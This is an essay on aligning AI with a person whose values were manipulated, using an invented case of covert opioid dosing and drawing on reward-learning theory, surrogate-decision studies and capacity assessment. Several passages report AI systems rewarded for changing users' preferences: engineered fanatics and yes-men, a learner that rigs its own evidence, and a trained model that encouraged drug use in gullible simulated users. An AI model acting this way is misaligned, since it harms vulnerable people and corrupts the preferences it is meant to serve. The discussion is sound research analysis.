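# Restoring a manipulated person's capacity to reflect, instead of guessing the values they lost

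## When a person's values were changed and no record of the old ones remains

People who work on AI alignment try to make AI systems act on what people want. This is difficult when someone has manipulated what a person wants through drugs, coercion or persuasion. In an invented example, Mara's partner secretly put opioids in her food for years. The dosing has now been discovered and the partner has left, but Mara calmly says she wants the supply to continue. She kept no diary, nobody who knew her earlier is around to ask, and her own recollections change from day to day. An AI system has the job of helping her.

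If the system acts on what Mara now says she wants, it continues the manipulation her partner began. It can't override her in favor of her earlier values, because nobody knows what they were. One proposal is to restore her reflective capacity instead of guessing those values. Reflective capacity is her ability to examine her desires with relevant information and without coercion, and to keep or revise them. She would then decide about the opioids herself.

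Parts of Mara's story have happened to real people. Walker, Hester and McCarthy (2023), in *The Use of Chemical Control Within Coercive Controlling Intimate Partner Violence*, used accounts from 37 victims and survivors of partner abuse in the UK and from nine professionals who support them. One of the professionals described a man who ground up his partner's sleeping tablets and mixed them into the sugar for her tea and coffee. A woman the researchers call Olivia took strong opioid painkillers from a man who told her they were "no big deal". She was addicted for two years and has been on drug treatment for 13 years since. *Are we seeing the unseen of human trafficking?*, an analysis of trafficking records from 2010 to 2020, lists psychoactive substances among the ways traffickers control their victims. These sources don't show how often all the elements of Mara's case occur together. Olivia,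 unlike Mara, remembers that she had long refused to date the man.

### What an AI system learns from a manipulated person

AI researchers often represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Developers usually estimate this rule from evidence, such as what people click on, which of two answers they prefer, or whether they press a thumbs-up button, rather than write it by hand. They then train the system to score well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the goal of this approach as minimising the gap between a person's true preferences and the learned model of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing techniques assume a single reward function that never changes. That simplification is tolerable for most purposes but not for Mara, because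 the evidence about what she wants is also evidence of what her partner did to her.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worked through a very similar case in his post *Heroin model*. In the model, an AI system can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. A person forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, while a person left alone will mildly avoid it. The system starts with the assumption that people act rationally on their preferences and a vague belief that they dislike heroin. Armstrong assigns a weight of 0.45 each to a strong dislike and a mild dislike, and the remaining 0.1 to the worst case, a strong liking. Leaving the person alone then has an expected score above 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15, and the system chooses that option.

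Then it learns exactly how people behave. Only one preference now fits the facts if the person is rational: a strong liking for heroin when someone has forced it on them, and a mild dislike otherwise. Under that preference forcing the drug scores 2 and leaving the person alone scores 1, so the system forces the drug. Armstrong's diagnosis is that heroin overwrote the person's preference while the assumption of rationality made the overwriting invisible. More observation would not have helped, since some sufficiently elaborate preference will fit any behaviour at all. Better prediction made the system act worse. (Armstrong later took up the general difficulty with a co-author: as the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) has it, even a bias towards simple explanations won't recover values from behaviour.)

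A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that behaviour after a forced dose shows that the person ranks more heroin above less, but not how good life on heroin is compared with life without it. Subtracting 1,000 from every score on the heroin side would not change the person's behaviour, so the system need not conclude that forcing the drug is a good idea. Armstrong accepted that behaviour does not determine this constant, but replied that he had meant the strength of the craving to count as evidence of the size of the reward. The commenter seems to be right that the model needs this extra assumption. Unfortunately, the point does little to help Mara, because her partner has already forced the drug on her, and on either version of the scores the system should get her more.

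Learning the reward function once and then holding it fixed does not help either. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system learns Bob's reward function after the change, its best policy is to keep him as he is, and to influence him again if he returns to his earlier views, whatever he wants by then. Periodic relearning may also fail, because Bob will express the changed preference again. A system that first interacts with Mara this week and adopts her present wishes as its permanent standard would count it as a failure if she lost interest in opioids.

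Asking Mara what she values can itself influence her answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people form preferences on the spot, influenced by wording and context. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Mara's answer may depend on who asks, how soon after a dose they ask, and how she thinks a wrong answer would affect her supply.

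### When the change wears off, and when a record survives

Many cases of manipulation are easier than Mara's, sometimes because the influence fades by itself. In the experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved people's reported value priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control condition without interaction. By the next task, the priorities had moved back towards their starting point. An AI system that suspects this kind of influence can wait and ask the person again.

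In other cases the change lasts but evidence of the earlier values survives. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 participants rate the immorality of acts on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to push each rating towards the other side of the midpoint. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and was 6.97 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings in the control condition barely moved. The sample was small and young. The evidence that the effect grew over the two weeks is weak, because the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation, but the evidence that it lasted is stronger.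 Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed the influence.

A value baseline is the set of values a person held before the manipulation, used as the standard for helping them now. The ratings from before the conversation provide one for anyone who wants to undo the change. A person's memory can also provide one. In *There’s a big tag on my head*, a set of interviews with women in Sydney who use methamphetamine, one woman said that a boyfriend had introduced her to the drug and that before him she had hated the thought of it. Her recollection may be inaccurate, but a helper can use it as a starting point.

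In Mara's case the change has lasted and no evidence of her earlier values remains, so helping her calls for a strategy without a value baseline. Even a good record would not settle everything. Kanwal and Tran cite a large literature on how people's priorities shift over a lifetime. A diary from when Mara was twenty would show what she valued then, but some of those values might have changed by now even without a partner or opioids involved.

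### Mara's first week under two strategies

One strategy is to infer the lost values and act on the estimate. Medicine uses a version of this called substituted judgement, in which someone decides for a patient by estimating what the patient would have chosen. In the first week, the AI system would collect whatever traces it could find, such as old purchases, past jobs, and what people of similar age and background say they would want if someone had secretly drugged them. If it estimated that the earlier Mara would have wanted to be free of opioids, it would decline to help her obtain more, book a detoxification programme and argue against her whenever she objected. If the estimate were wrong, nothing in the system's evidence would reveal the error, because no record of her old values remains. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that where data are sparse,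 aligning a model to a rough guess at someone's reflective preferences may undermine the autonomy that the guess was supposed to protect.

The other strategy restores the capacity to reflect. During the same week, the AI system tells Mara plainly what her partner did and for how long. It makes sure that nobody who benefits from her dependence controls her supply. It helps her see a clinician who can keep her stable, so that she isn't deciding while intoxicated or in withdrawal. Bodily states change what people want in the moment, as the research that Kanwal and Tran review shows for hunger and arousal. The system sets out her options, including continuing to take opioids, and doesn't press for a decision by Friday. Once she can think the matter over, it asks her what she wants and helps her with that, even if she wants more opioids.

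The two strategies might look much alike for a few days, and Mara sees a clinician under both. They differ once she has heard everything, has thought about it, and still wants to go on. A system that acts on inferred values then has a reason to keep resisting her, while one that aims to restore her capacity to reflect has done so and should help her.

The argument for restoration is that it repairs what the manipulation damaged or bypassed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) adopts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. On that account, the partner wronged Mara by bypassing her judgement, whatever she valued at the time, so repair can begin without knowing what those values were. Restoration also leaves her free to develop new values. According to the abstract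 of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system devoted to recovering Mara's old values could easily prevent legitimate changes.

Restoration needs its own standard, though. This capacity baseline is the level of reflective ability that counts as restored. Clinicians have tests for something similar. Whoever sets the baseline also determines how long Mara waits before her answer is accepted.

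### Why "satisfy her preferences" rewards changing them

If a developer tries to avoid both strategies by instructing the AI system to satisfy Mara's preferences, whatever they are, the system can score well by changing those preferences. This may be much easier than changing the world to suit her.

Suppose the system scores each step by whatever Bob wants at that step. The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100 because Bob still dislikes it. Every later piece scores 100 because by then he likes it. The running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so over three or more steps, the system's best plan is to convert him, even if it has no goal of harming him.

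Armstrong analysed the incentive in more general terms in a post called *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He reads "satisfy human preferences" as a sum over all the goals a person might have, in which each goal counts only if the person agrees to it:

R = Σ A(u) · u

Here u is the score on one possible goal, and A(u) is 1 if the person agrees to have that goal maximised and 0 if not. If the AI system can't affect A, it serves the goals the person has. If it can, it gets the highest total by getting the person to agree to whichever goal is easiest to score highly on. Armstrong calls the result an engineered fanatic. A fanatic version of Mara would care only about her next dose and would be easy to satisfy.

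He hoped that this kind of manipulation would be detectable. Suppose a developer multiplies the scores for one goal, say painting, by 100. If the system cannot influence Mara, this change of units doesn't affect what it does. If it can influence her, painting may now offer the easiest high score, and the system would try to make her a fanatical painter instead. A developer could therefore check whether the values a person ends up with depend on an arbitrary choice of units in the system, which would show that something has gone wrong.

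The check fails for the other kind of person a system might produce, the yes-man, who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is convenient under almost any choice of units, so changing the units reveals no problem. It would take very little to turn Mara into one. In the discussion under *Heroin model*, Armstrong notes that an AI system could ask a dependent person whether some goal is their true one and offer heroin for a yes. If the system then assumes that the answer is honest, it can "discover" any preference. Whoever controls Mara's opioids can get her to agree to nearly anything, including claims about how well she is reflecting. A system that restores her capacity to reflect would have to earn her trust without controlling her supply.

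*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the wider class of agents that learn a reward function while already optimising for it. There is also some experimental evidence for the incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs, because they rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of the users could be won over this way, the model learned to recognise them from background hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and still gave the rest sensible advice. Since the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens to real people. It does show that such targeting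 can arise without anyone intending it, and Mara, who is dependent and isolated, would be an obvious target.

An alternative is to tie the instruction to the preferences Mara would have had if nobody had interfered, but this would require knowing the values that nobody can recover. Armstrong considers this kind of counterfactual definition and also finds it unclear how to state one.

Restoration raises two questions. The first is whether it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with Mara's choices for her own good. She asked for opioids, not for a clinician, a week of stability or an account of what her partner did, and an AI system that requires these before it helps puts its judgement ahead of hers to some extent. The second is whether restoration solves the baseline problem, which is the difficulty of choosing, without circular reasoning, the state of a person against which to judge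 a change in them. Restoration replaces the value baseline with a capacity baseline, but somebody still has to decide what counts as adequate reflection. If Mara thinks it all over and still wants the drug, and her helpers conclude from this that she has not yet thought enough, they may not have solved the baseline problem at all.

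## Inferring the lost values, and why the evidence runs out

A system that tries to infer Mara's earlier values can do better than guess at random. It can compare her with similar people and, with some luck, might find a cousin who remembers her or a box of old letters. It could also estimate what she would want if she were better informed.

A few known values can reveal many others. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met this person but is confident that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens their health, which they almost certainly care about. The general formula is:

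V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here V(o) is how much a person values an outcome o, and r(o) is how much they value it for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference they expect o to make to something else they care about. Someone who values a flu vaccination only because it prevents flu would stop valuing it if they learned they were already immune.

If an old email shows that Mara badly wanted to run her own business, the system could infer that she would have disliked a drug that made her too drowsy to work. But to infer this, the system must already have some of her old values. It also needs r(o) for the opioids, which years of dosing probably changed most.

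Extrapolation goes further by correcting a person's mistakes. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for humanity as a whole and called it coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Philosophers such as Peter Railton had already defended a similar idea about individuals, often called an idealised-adviser theory. It holds that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. If someone wants to smoke only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, a system that extrapolates would not help them, whereas De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should.

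Extrapolation has to start from some version of the person, though. If the system starts with Mara as she is today and adds true information, the extrapolated Mara may still want opioids, because her craving doesn't have to depend on a mistake. If the system also removes the craving, its designer has already decided that the craving isn't really hers. Starting with the earlier Mara would avoid this problem, but nobody knows what she valued.

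In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) suggests looking beyond a person's choices. Wanting and liking involve different processes in the brain, and Sotala proposes, as a preliminary conjecture, that liking is the better guide to what matters to people. If Mara craves opioids without enjoying them, that is useful evidence about her present state, but it doesn't reveal what she cared about before.

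### Why the same behaviour supports opposite advice

All these methods need a rule for inferring what people want from what they do or say. In Armstrong's heroin model, the rule was that people always act rationally on their preferences, and this rule made good evidence harmful. Under the system's starting beliefs, forcing the drug on people had an expected score of at most 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. After the system learned how people behave, forcing the drug became the better option.

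Armstrong contrasts this with a rule under which anyone forced to take heroin craves more, whatever they wanted before. Because the craving is then no evidence of a preference, the system would infer the person's preference from their behaviour without the drug. They mildly avoid heroin, so the system would leave them alone.

The better rule protects Mara from a system that takes her craving at face value, but it also removes most of the evidence about her. There is no record of how she behaved before the dosing, so the system can rely only on its prior assumptions about people in general.

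Another example of Armstrong's shows why observation can't settle which rule is right. An AI system can secretly inject someone with heroin or leave them alone. The system correctly predicts that the person will choose more heroin if injected and a large feast if not. To explain this behaviour, it needs a reward function and a decision rule that turns the reward into choices.

Armstrong considers three rewards. The first is pleasure, which is 1 for heroin and 1/3 for the feast. The second is enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people generally endorse as genuine, which is 0 for heroin and 1/2 for the feast. The third is a mixed reward that counts pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise. The person might be fully rational, or rational except that an injection makes them choose heroin regardless of what they want.

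| Reward | Decision rule | Fits the behaviour? | Score if injected | Score if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Either | No, it predicts heroin without an injection | | |
| Enjoyment | Always rational | No, it predicts a feast after an injection | | |
| Mixed | Always rational | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mixed | Rational unless injected | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enjoyment | Rational unless injected | Yes | 0 | 1/2 |

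The pairs that fit predict exactly the same behaviour. Yet the system should inject the person if the mixed reward is correct, and should leave them alone if enjoyment is. (Armstrong also uses such pairs to measure whether behaviour still responds to a person's values, but one has to choose a pair before measuring.)

Most people would readily choose the last row because they already believe that heroin can take over someone's choices, not because the observations show it. Armstrong points out that one could also describe people as loving opiates and becoming irrational whenever they go without an injection.

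### Armstrong and Mindermann's general result

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Even if a system knows what a person would do in every situation, it can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. For every reward function, some decision rule leads to the person's actual behaviour, because a rule can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

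Whatever the system does, it falls short of the best outcome under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The system can't rule out that reward function without an assumption about how the person makes decisions.

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, but some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that Mara wants nothing and happens to ask for opioids. Another is that she values each action she takes at the moment she takes it, and nothing else. A third is that she values avoiding those actions and always does what she values least.

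Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. Write p for a decision rule, R for a reward and p(R) for the behaviour they produce together. Define −p as the rule that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so someone who wants R and pursues it behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite but acts against it. The program for the reversed explanation is about as long as the program for the original.

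The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person. The results don't rule out inferring what someone wants, since people do it routinely. People also often agree about what others want, so they must share further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A cousin who said that Mara "isn't herself" would be using one.

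Developers could build such assumptions into an AI system, for example by having it disregard any desire that secret dosing produced. That seems a good assumption to make about Mara, but it only determines which evidence the system should ignore and doesn't reveal what she wanted before the dosing.

Relying on witnesses requires assumptions too. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the *Pitfalls* paper on reward learning, describes a hypothetical AI system trying to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and always acts on the answer, it learns something, though possibly the wrong thing. Suppose instead that it doesn't have to act on a guard's answer until it is certain which guard is truthful. If it expects to hear "cake" and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating before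 it becomes certain, or force the truthful guard to say "death". A system interviewing Mara's relatives could similarly check the reliability of only those whose answers would make its job easier.

### How well relatives and algorithms predict patients' choices

Doctors can't wait for a solution to these problems when a patient is unconscious, so they often ask a relative or another surrogate for a substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this practice combines an estimate of what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should decide the same way. Researchers have tested the accuracy of these estimates many times.

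In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found doctors less accurate than either.

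Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that anyone will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. On a subset of the scenarios, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no measurable advantage.

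Such percentages can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered imagined strokes, surrogates predicted 76.5% of patients' choices. But their scores on kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged only from −0.02 to 0.18. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of predictions were correct because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. A system that assumed Mara wanted what most people want would likewise be wrong if her wishes were unusual.

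Studies of dementia and similar conditions are no more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Discussing one's wishes in advance may not help much either. A 1994 study in that review linked earlier discussion to a 29% gain in accuracy, but Shalowitz and colleagues found no overall benefit. According to *I Wish I Knew*, the only apparent effect of such conversations is that surrogates become less likely to say they don't know.

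People may make these errors partly because they draw on their own preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 6,000 people advised on imagined patients. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves recommended it more often for others. Even when the patient had left a written request for such treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. The study measured recommendations rather than accuracy, and it used simplified cases. Still, it gives some reason to worry that relatives who disapprove of opioids would misremember Mara as having disapproved of them too.

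Algorithms may do somewhat better than relatives. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey large numbers of people about their characteristics and treatment preferences, and use the answers to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first version built with machine learning, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, one on the kind of data found in health records and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

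A more ambitious plan is to train a language model on a patient's own words. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend this plan in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but they have not yet finished and tested their prototype. They cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. An interview with Mara today would mostly record the preferences she has after years of dosing, so even a very accurate model based on it would mostly predict those preferences instead of the ones she lost.

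*Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that none of these tools had entered clinical use 18 years after they were first proposed. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes some critics' objection that relying on statistics about similar people fails to respect a patient's own values. It can also be hard to decide what a predictor should predict. A BMJ blog post about a planned resuscitation tool describes a choice between the instruction in a patient's file, the one the patient would have wanted, and the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on. A similar choice arises for Mara's system, between her values at twenty and those she might have developed by now.

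### Why accuracy needs an answer to check against

These accuracy figures depend on someone who can supply the right answer. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that researchers cannot determine what an incapacitated patient wants at the time. Researchers instead ask someone who can still answer what they would choose if they were in a coma, then compare that choice with the surrogate's prediction.

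Earp and colleagues accept that this is a serious limit on any method, including theirs. There may be no record of what a patient wanted. Patients can't confirm a prediction while incapacitated, or at all if they die without recovering. Those who recover may give a different answer from the one they would have given earlier, perhaps because the illness changed them. As a partial remedy, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would make predictions from earlier data and compare them with what each person says shortly before the loss and, where possible, after recovery.

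It is too late to do this for Mara. She might stop taking opioids for a year and then say that she had always hated the idea of them. But by then her clinicians, her new friends and the AI system would have influenced her, so nobody could check whether she was right about her past.

A developer could test the system on other people who kept diaries before they were manipulated. The developer would hide the diaries, let the system infer each person's earlier values, and compare its answers with what the person wrote. Good results would be some reason to trust the system. But people whose diaries survive may differ from people whose partners isolated them for years, and the developer could not measure how much this matters. Even if the system were right 70% of the time, the developer would not know whether it was right about Mara.

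### When an uncertain estimate is still worth having

Earp and colleagues reply that some uncertainty is unavoidable when a patient can't decide. Switching to another standard, such as the patient's best interests, doesn't remove it. Requiring certainty would also rule out human surrogates. They conclude that doctors should use the best approximation available and compare methods with one another, rather than stop trying to respect what the patient would have wanted.

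This argument is good when the patient is in a coma. Someone has to decide about the ventilator, so even a small gain in accuracy is worth having, especially for patients without relatives. But Mara is awake and can talk, and she may be able to decide for herself in a few weeks. We therefore have to compare the estimate with the answer she might give later, as well as with having no estimate.

It is also harder to show that an estimate would beat no estimate in Mara's case. We know the Swiss models do better than a coin toss because researchers compared their predictions with real answers. To claim the same for Mara, we have to assume that she resembles the people for whom the predictions worked.

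The system can still safely assume some things about Mara, such as that she wouldn't have wanted her partner to secretly drug her food, since hardly anyone would. This counts heavily against the partner, but it doesn't settle what to do now that she is dependent on opioids. She could come off them gradually, take a prescribed substitute for years, or continue as she is. People who agree that the partner wronged her may still disagree about which option is best, and the earlier Mara might have chosen any of them.

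An estimate can help without settling the matter. If Mara is too ill in the first few days to choose between two clinics, the system could use what similar people usually prefer, provided she can change clinics later. Earp and colleagues also welcome a suggestion that a predictor could draft someone's advance directive, a document stating their wishes for future treatment. The person would then approve or edit the draft while still able to. The system could offer Mara its reconstruction of her old values as a similar draft, and she could cross out whatever seemed wrong to her, as long as she was able to disagree with it.

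## What reflective capacity is and how it is tested

Mara can cross out the mistakes in a reconstruction of her old values only if she can judge it. Anyone who wants an AI system to restore that ability has to explain what it is and how to test for it. Medicine has a partial answer, because doctors often have to determine whether a patient can make a decision for themselves.

### The four abilities and the MacArthur interview

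The dominant model of decision-making capacity in the United States comes from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. On this model, a patient has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason with it and communicate a choice. The law in England and Wales uses a similar list (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024, *The ability to value*), but also requires that the patient can retain the information.

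Capacity always concerns a particular decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, a person can be capable of making one decision but not another. Mara might be able to choose a dentist on a day when she can't weigh the risks of detoxification.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), published in 1997 by Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague, is an interview that tests for the four abilities. It usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013). The interviewer explains the patient's condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, and then asks questions. Each answer scores 2 if adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence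 in Alzheimer’s Disease* describes what the interviewer looks for. The last column of the table gives imagined examples of Mara doing well when a clinician offers her a prescribed opioid substitute.

| Ability | What the interviewer looks for | Maximum score | A good answer from Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The patient can put the information in their own words | 6 | She explains what the substitute does and what its risks are |
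| Appreciation | The patient accepts that the information applies to them and that treatment might help | 4 | She accepts that she is dependent on opioids herself |
| Reasoning | The patient compares the options and thinks of consequences, including some the interviewer didn't mention | 8 | She works out how daily visits to a pharmacy would affect her job |
| Expressing a choice | The patient clearly states what they want | 2 | She says which option she prefers |

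*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that the manual gives neither a pass mark nor a total score, although some researchers have proposed cut-offs. A total could mislead, since someone might understand everything about an illness but not believe they have it. A clinician therefore judges whether the patient is able to decide, based on the scores, the patient's records and a conversation with the patient.

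Stating a choice clearly is the easiest of the four abilities. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 patients scored an average of 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice, but only 0.7 for understanding benefits and risks and 0.7 for comparing options. When Mara calmly says she wants the supply to continue, she gives very little evidence about the other three abilities.

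Clinicians agree closely when they score the same interview. Bilanakis and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 39 psychiatric inpatients, and their agreement on the four abilities ranged from 0.96 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Two of the three worked from a recording of the third's interview, so the study doesn't show whether a second interview would have produced the same scores.

A good performance shows that a person can take in information and use it to choose in light of what matters to them, but it doesn't show how those things came to matter. Even if Mara's partner had changed what she cares about, she could still answer every question well.

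### Patients who reason well about an illness that changed their values

In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The patients also took the MacCAT-T and filled in questionnaires about their symptoms. According to Grisso and Appelbaum's summary in *Appreciating anorexia* (2006), the patients generally understood the nature of anorexia and its possible consequences, typically had no difficulty reasoning about treatment, and did not usually deny having a disorder. Tan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the illness may compromise a patient's competence, partly by making it harder to process thoughts and partly by changing her values. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* gives the example of someone for whom being thin has become more important than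 life. Such a patient can know that she may die of starvation and still refuse food.

Another set of interviews supports this picture. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 from four treatment centres in southern England. They asked open questions, such as whether it is ever acceptable to make people have treatment they don't agree to. Many participants thought anorexia makes people less able to decide about treatment. They said the illness comes to feel like part of who a person is, changes what she values, makes her struggle over control, and makes it hard for her to think about the risks. All 29 thought it right to impose treatment to save a life, and many who had resisted treatment were later grateful for it. Participants agreed much less about compulsion when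 the patient's life was not in danger.

These interviews are good evidence that patients feel their values change, but weaker evidence about which values are really the patient's own. The researchers recruited through treatment centres, so they were unlikely to meet people who had avoided treatment and never regretted it. Therapists often encourage patients to think of anorexia as separate from themselves, which may have influenced how participants described it. The researchers also had only participants' own accounts of what they valued before falling ill.

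Patients with anorexia do not always do well on the MacCAT-T. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women in which clinicians judged 46 to have full capacity and 24 to have diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity. These similar totals don't prove that the two methods picked out the same women. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* notes that some patients do not want to die but don't see the danger as imminent. Their difficulty looks more like a failure of appreciation than a change in values.

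A patient may also refuse for reasons other than the ones she gives. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (2013) argues from interviews with patients that anxiety can dominate their beliefs, so that their real grounds for a decision differ from their stated ones. An interviewer who scores only the stated reasons would miss this.

Doctors disagree about whether patients with anorexia can make appropriate decisions. Takimoto's *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (2022) reports that 23% of surveyed physicians in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the US said these patients lack the capacity to do so. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* reports that 56% of psychiatrists agreed that anorexia compromises an adolescent's competence to decide about treatment, while 72% agreed that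 a refusal doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes. Some psychiatrists apparently doubted that the wishes were the patient's own without doubting her competence.

Harcarik and colleagues want to add a fifth ability to the model, the ability to value. A person with this ability has values and can access them, reason with them and act on the result. They distinguish valuing something from wanting it, because people can want something they consider unimportant or wish they didn't want. One patient they quote knew what she wanted to do but had difficulty doing it. She longed to eat a bowl of melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but when the moment came, her hands shook and she couldn't.

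Harcarik and colleagues are careful not to judge what people value. They would find that someone lacks capacity on these grounds only if the impairment is substantial and some dysfunction of the brain or mind explains it. Someone who wants a healthy limb amputated because it feels alien to them may still compare a future with the limb and one without it perfectly well. By the same reasoning, a patient who has steadily weighed life against thinness and prefers thinness may have an intact ability to value, however terrible the choice. Appelbaum has objected to such additions that any new criterion should first prove accurate and reliable, and Harcarik and colleagues admit that they have no data on this yet. An assessor can also reason in a circle. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that some assessors presume incapacity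 because the patient has anorexia. (Whether any capacity test can be neutral about values is a further dispute.)

### What makes a desire someone's own

Philosophers who write about autonomy start instead by asking what makes a desire a person's own. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they care which of their desires move them to act. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and struggles against it. The other, the willing addict, is glad to have it and would try to revive it if it began to fade. Frankfurt argued that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't stop if he tried, because he endorses the desire that moves him.

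This seems to capture an important difference between the patient who longs to eat melon and the patient who regards anorexia as part of who she is. But whoever produces a desire in someone may also be able to make that person endorse it. If years of covert dosing had made Mara both crave opioids and approve of the craving, she would satisfy Frankfurt's condition.

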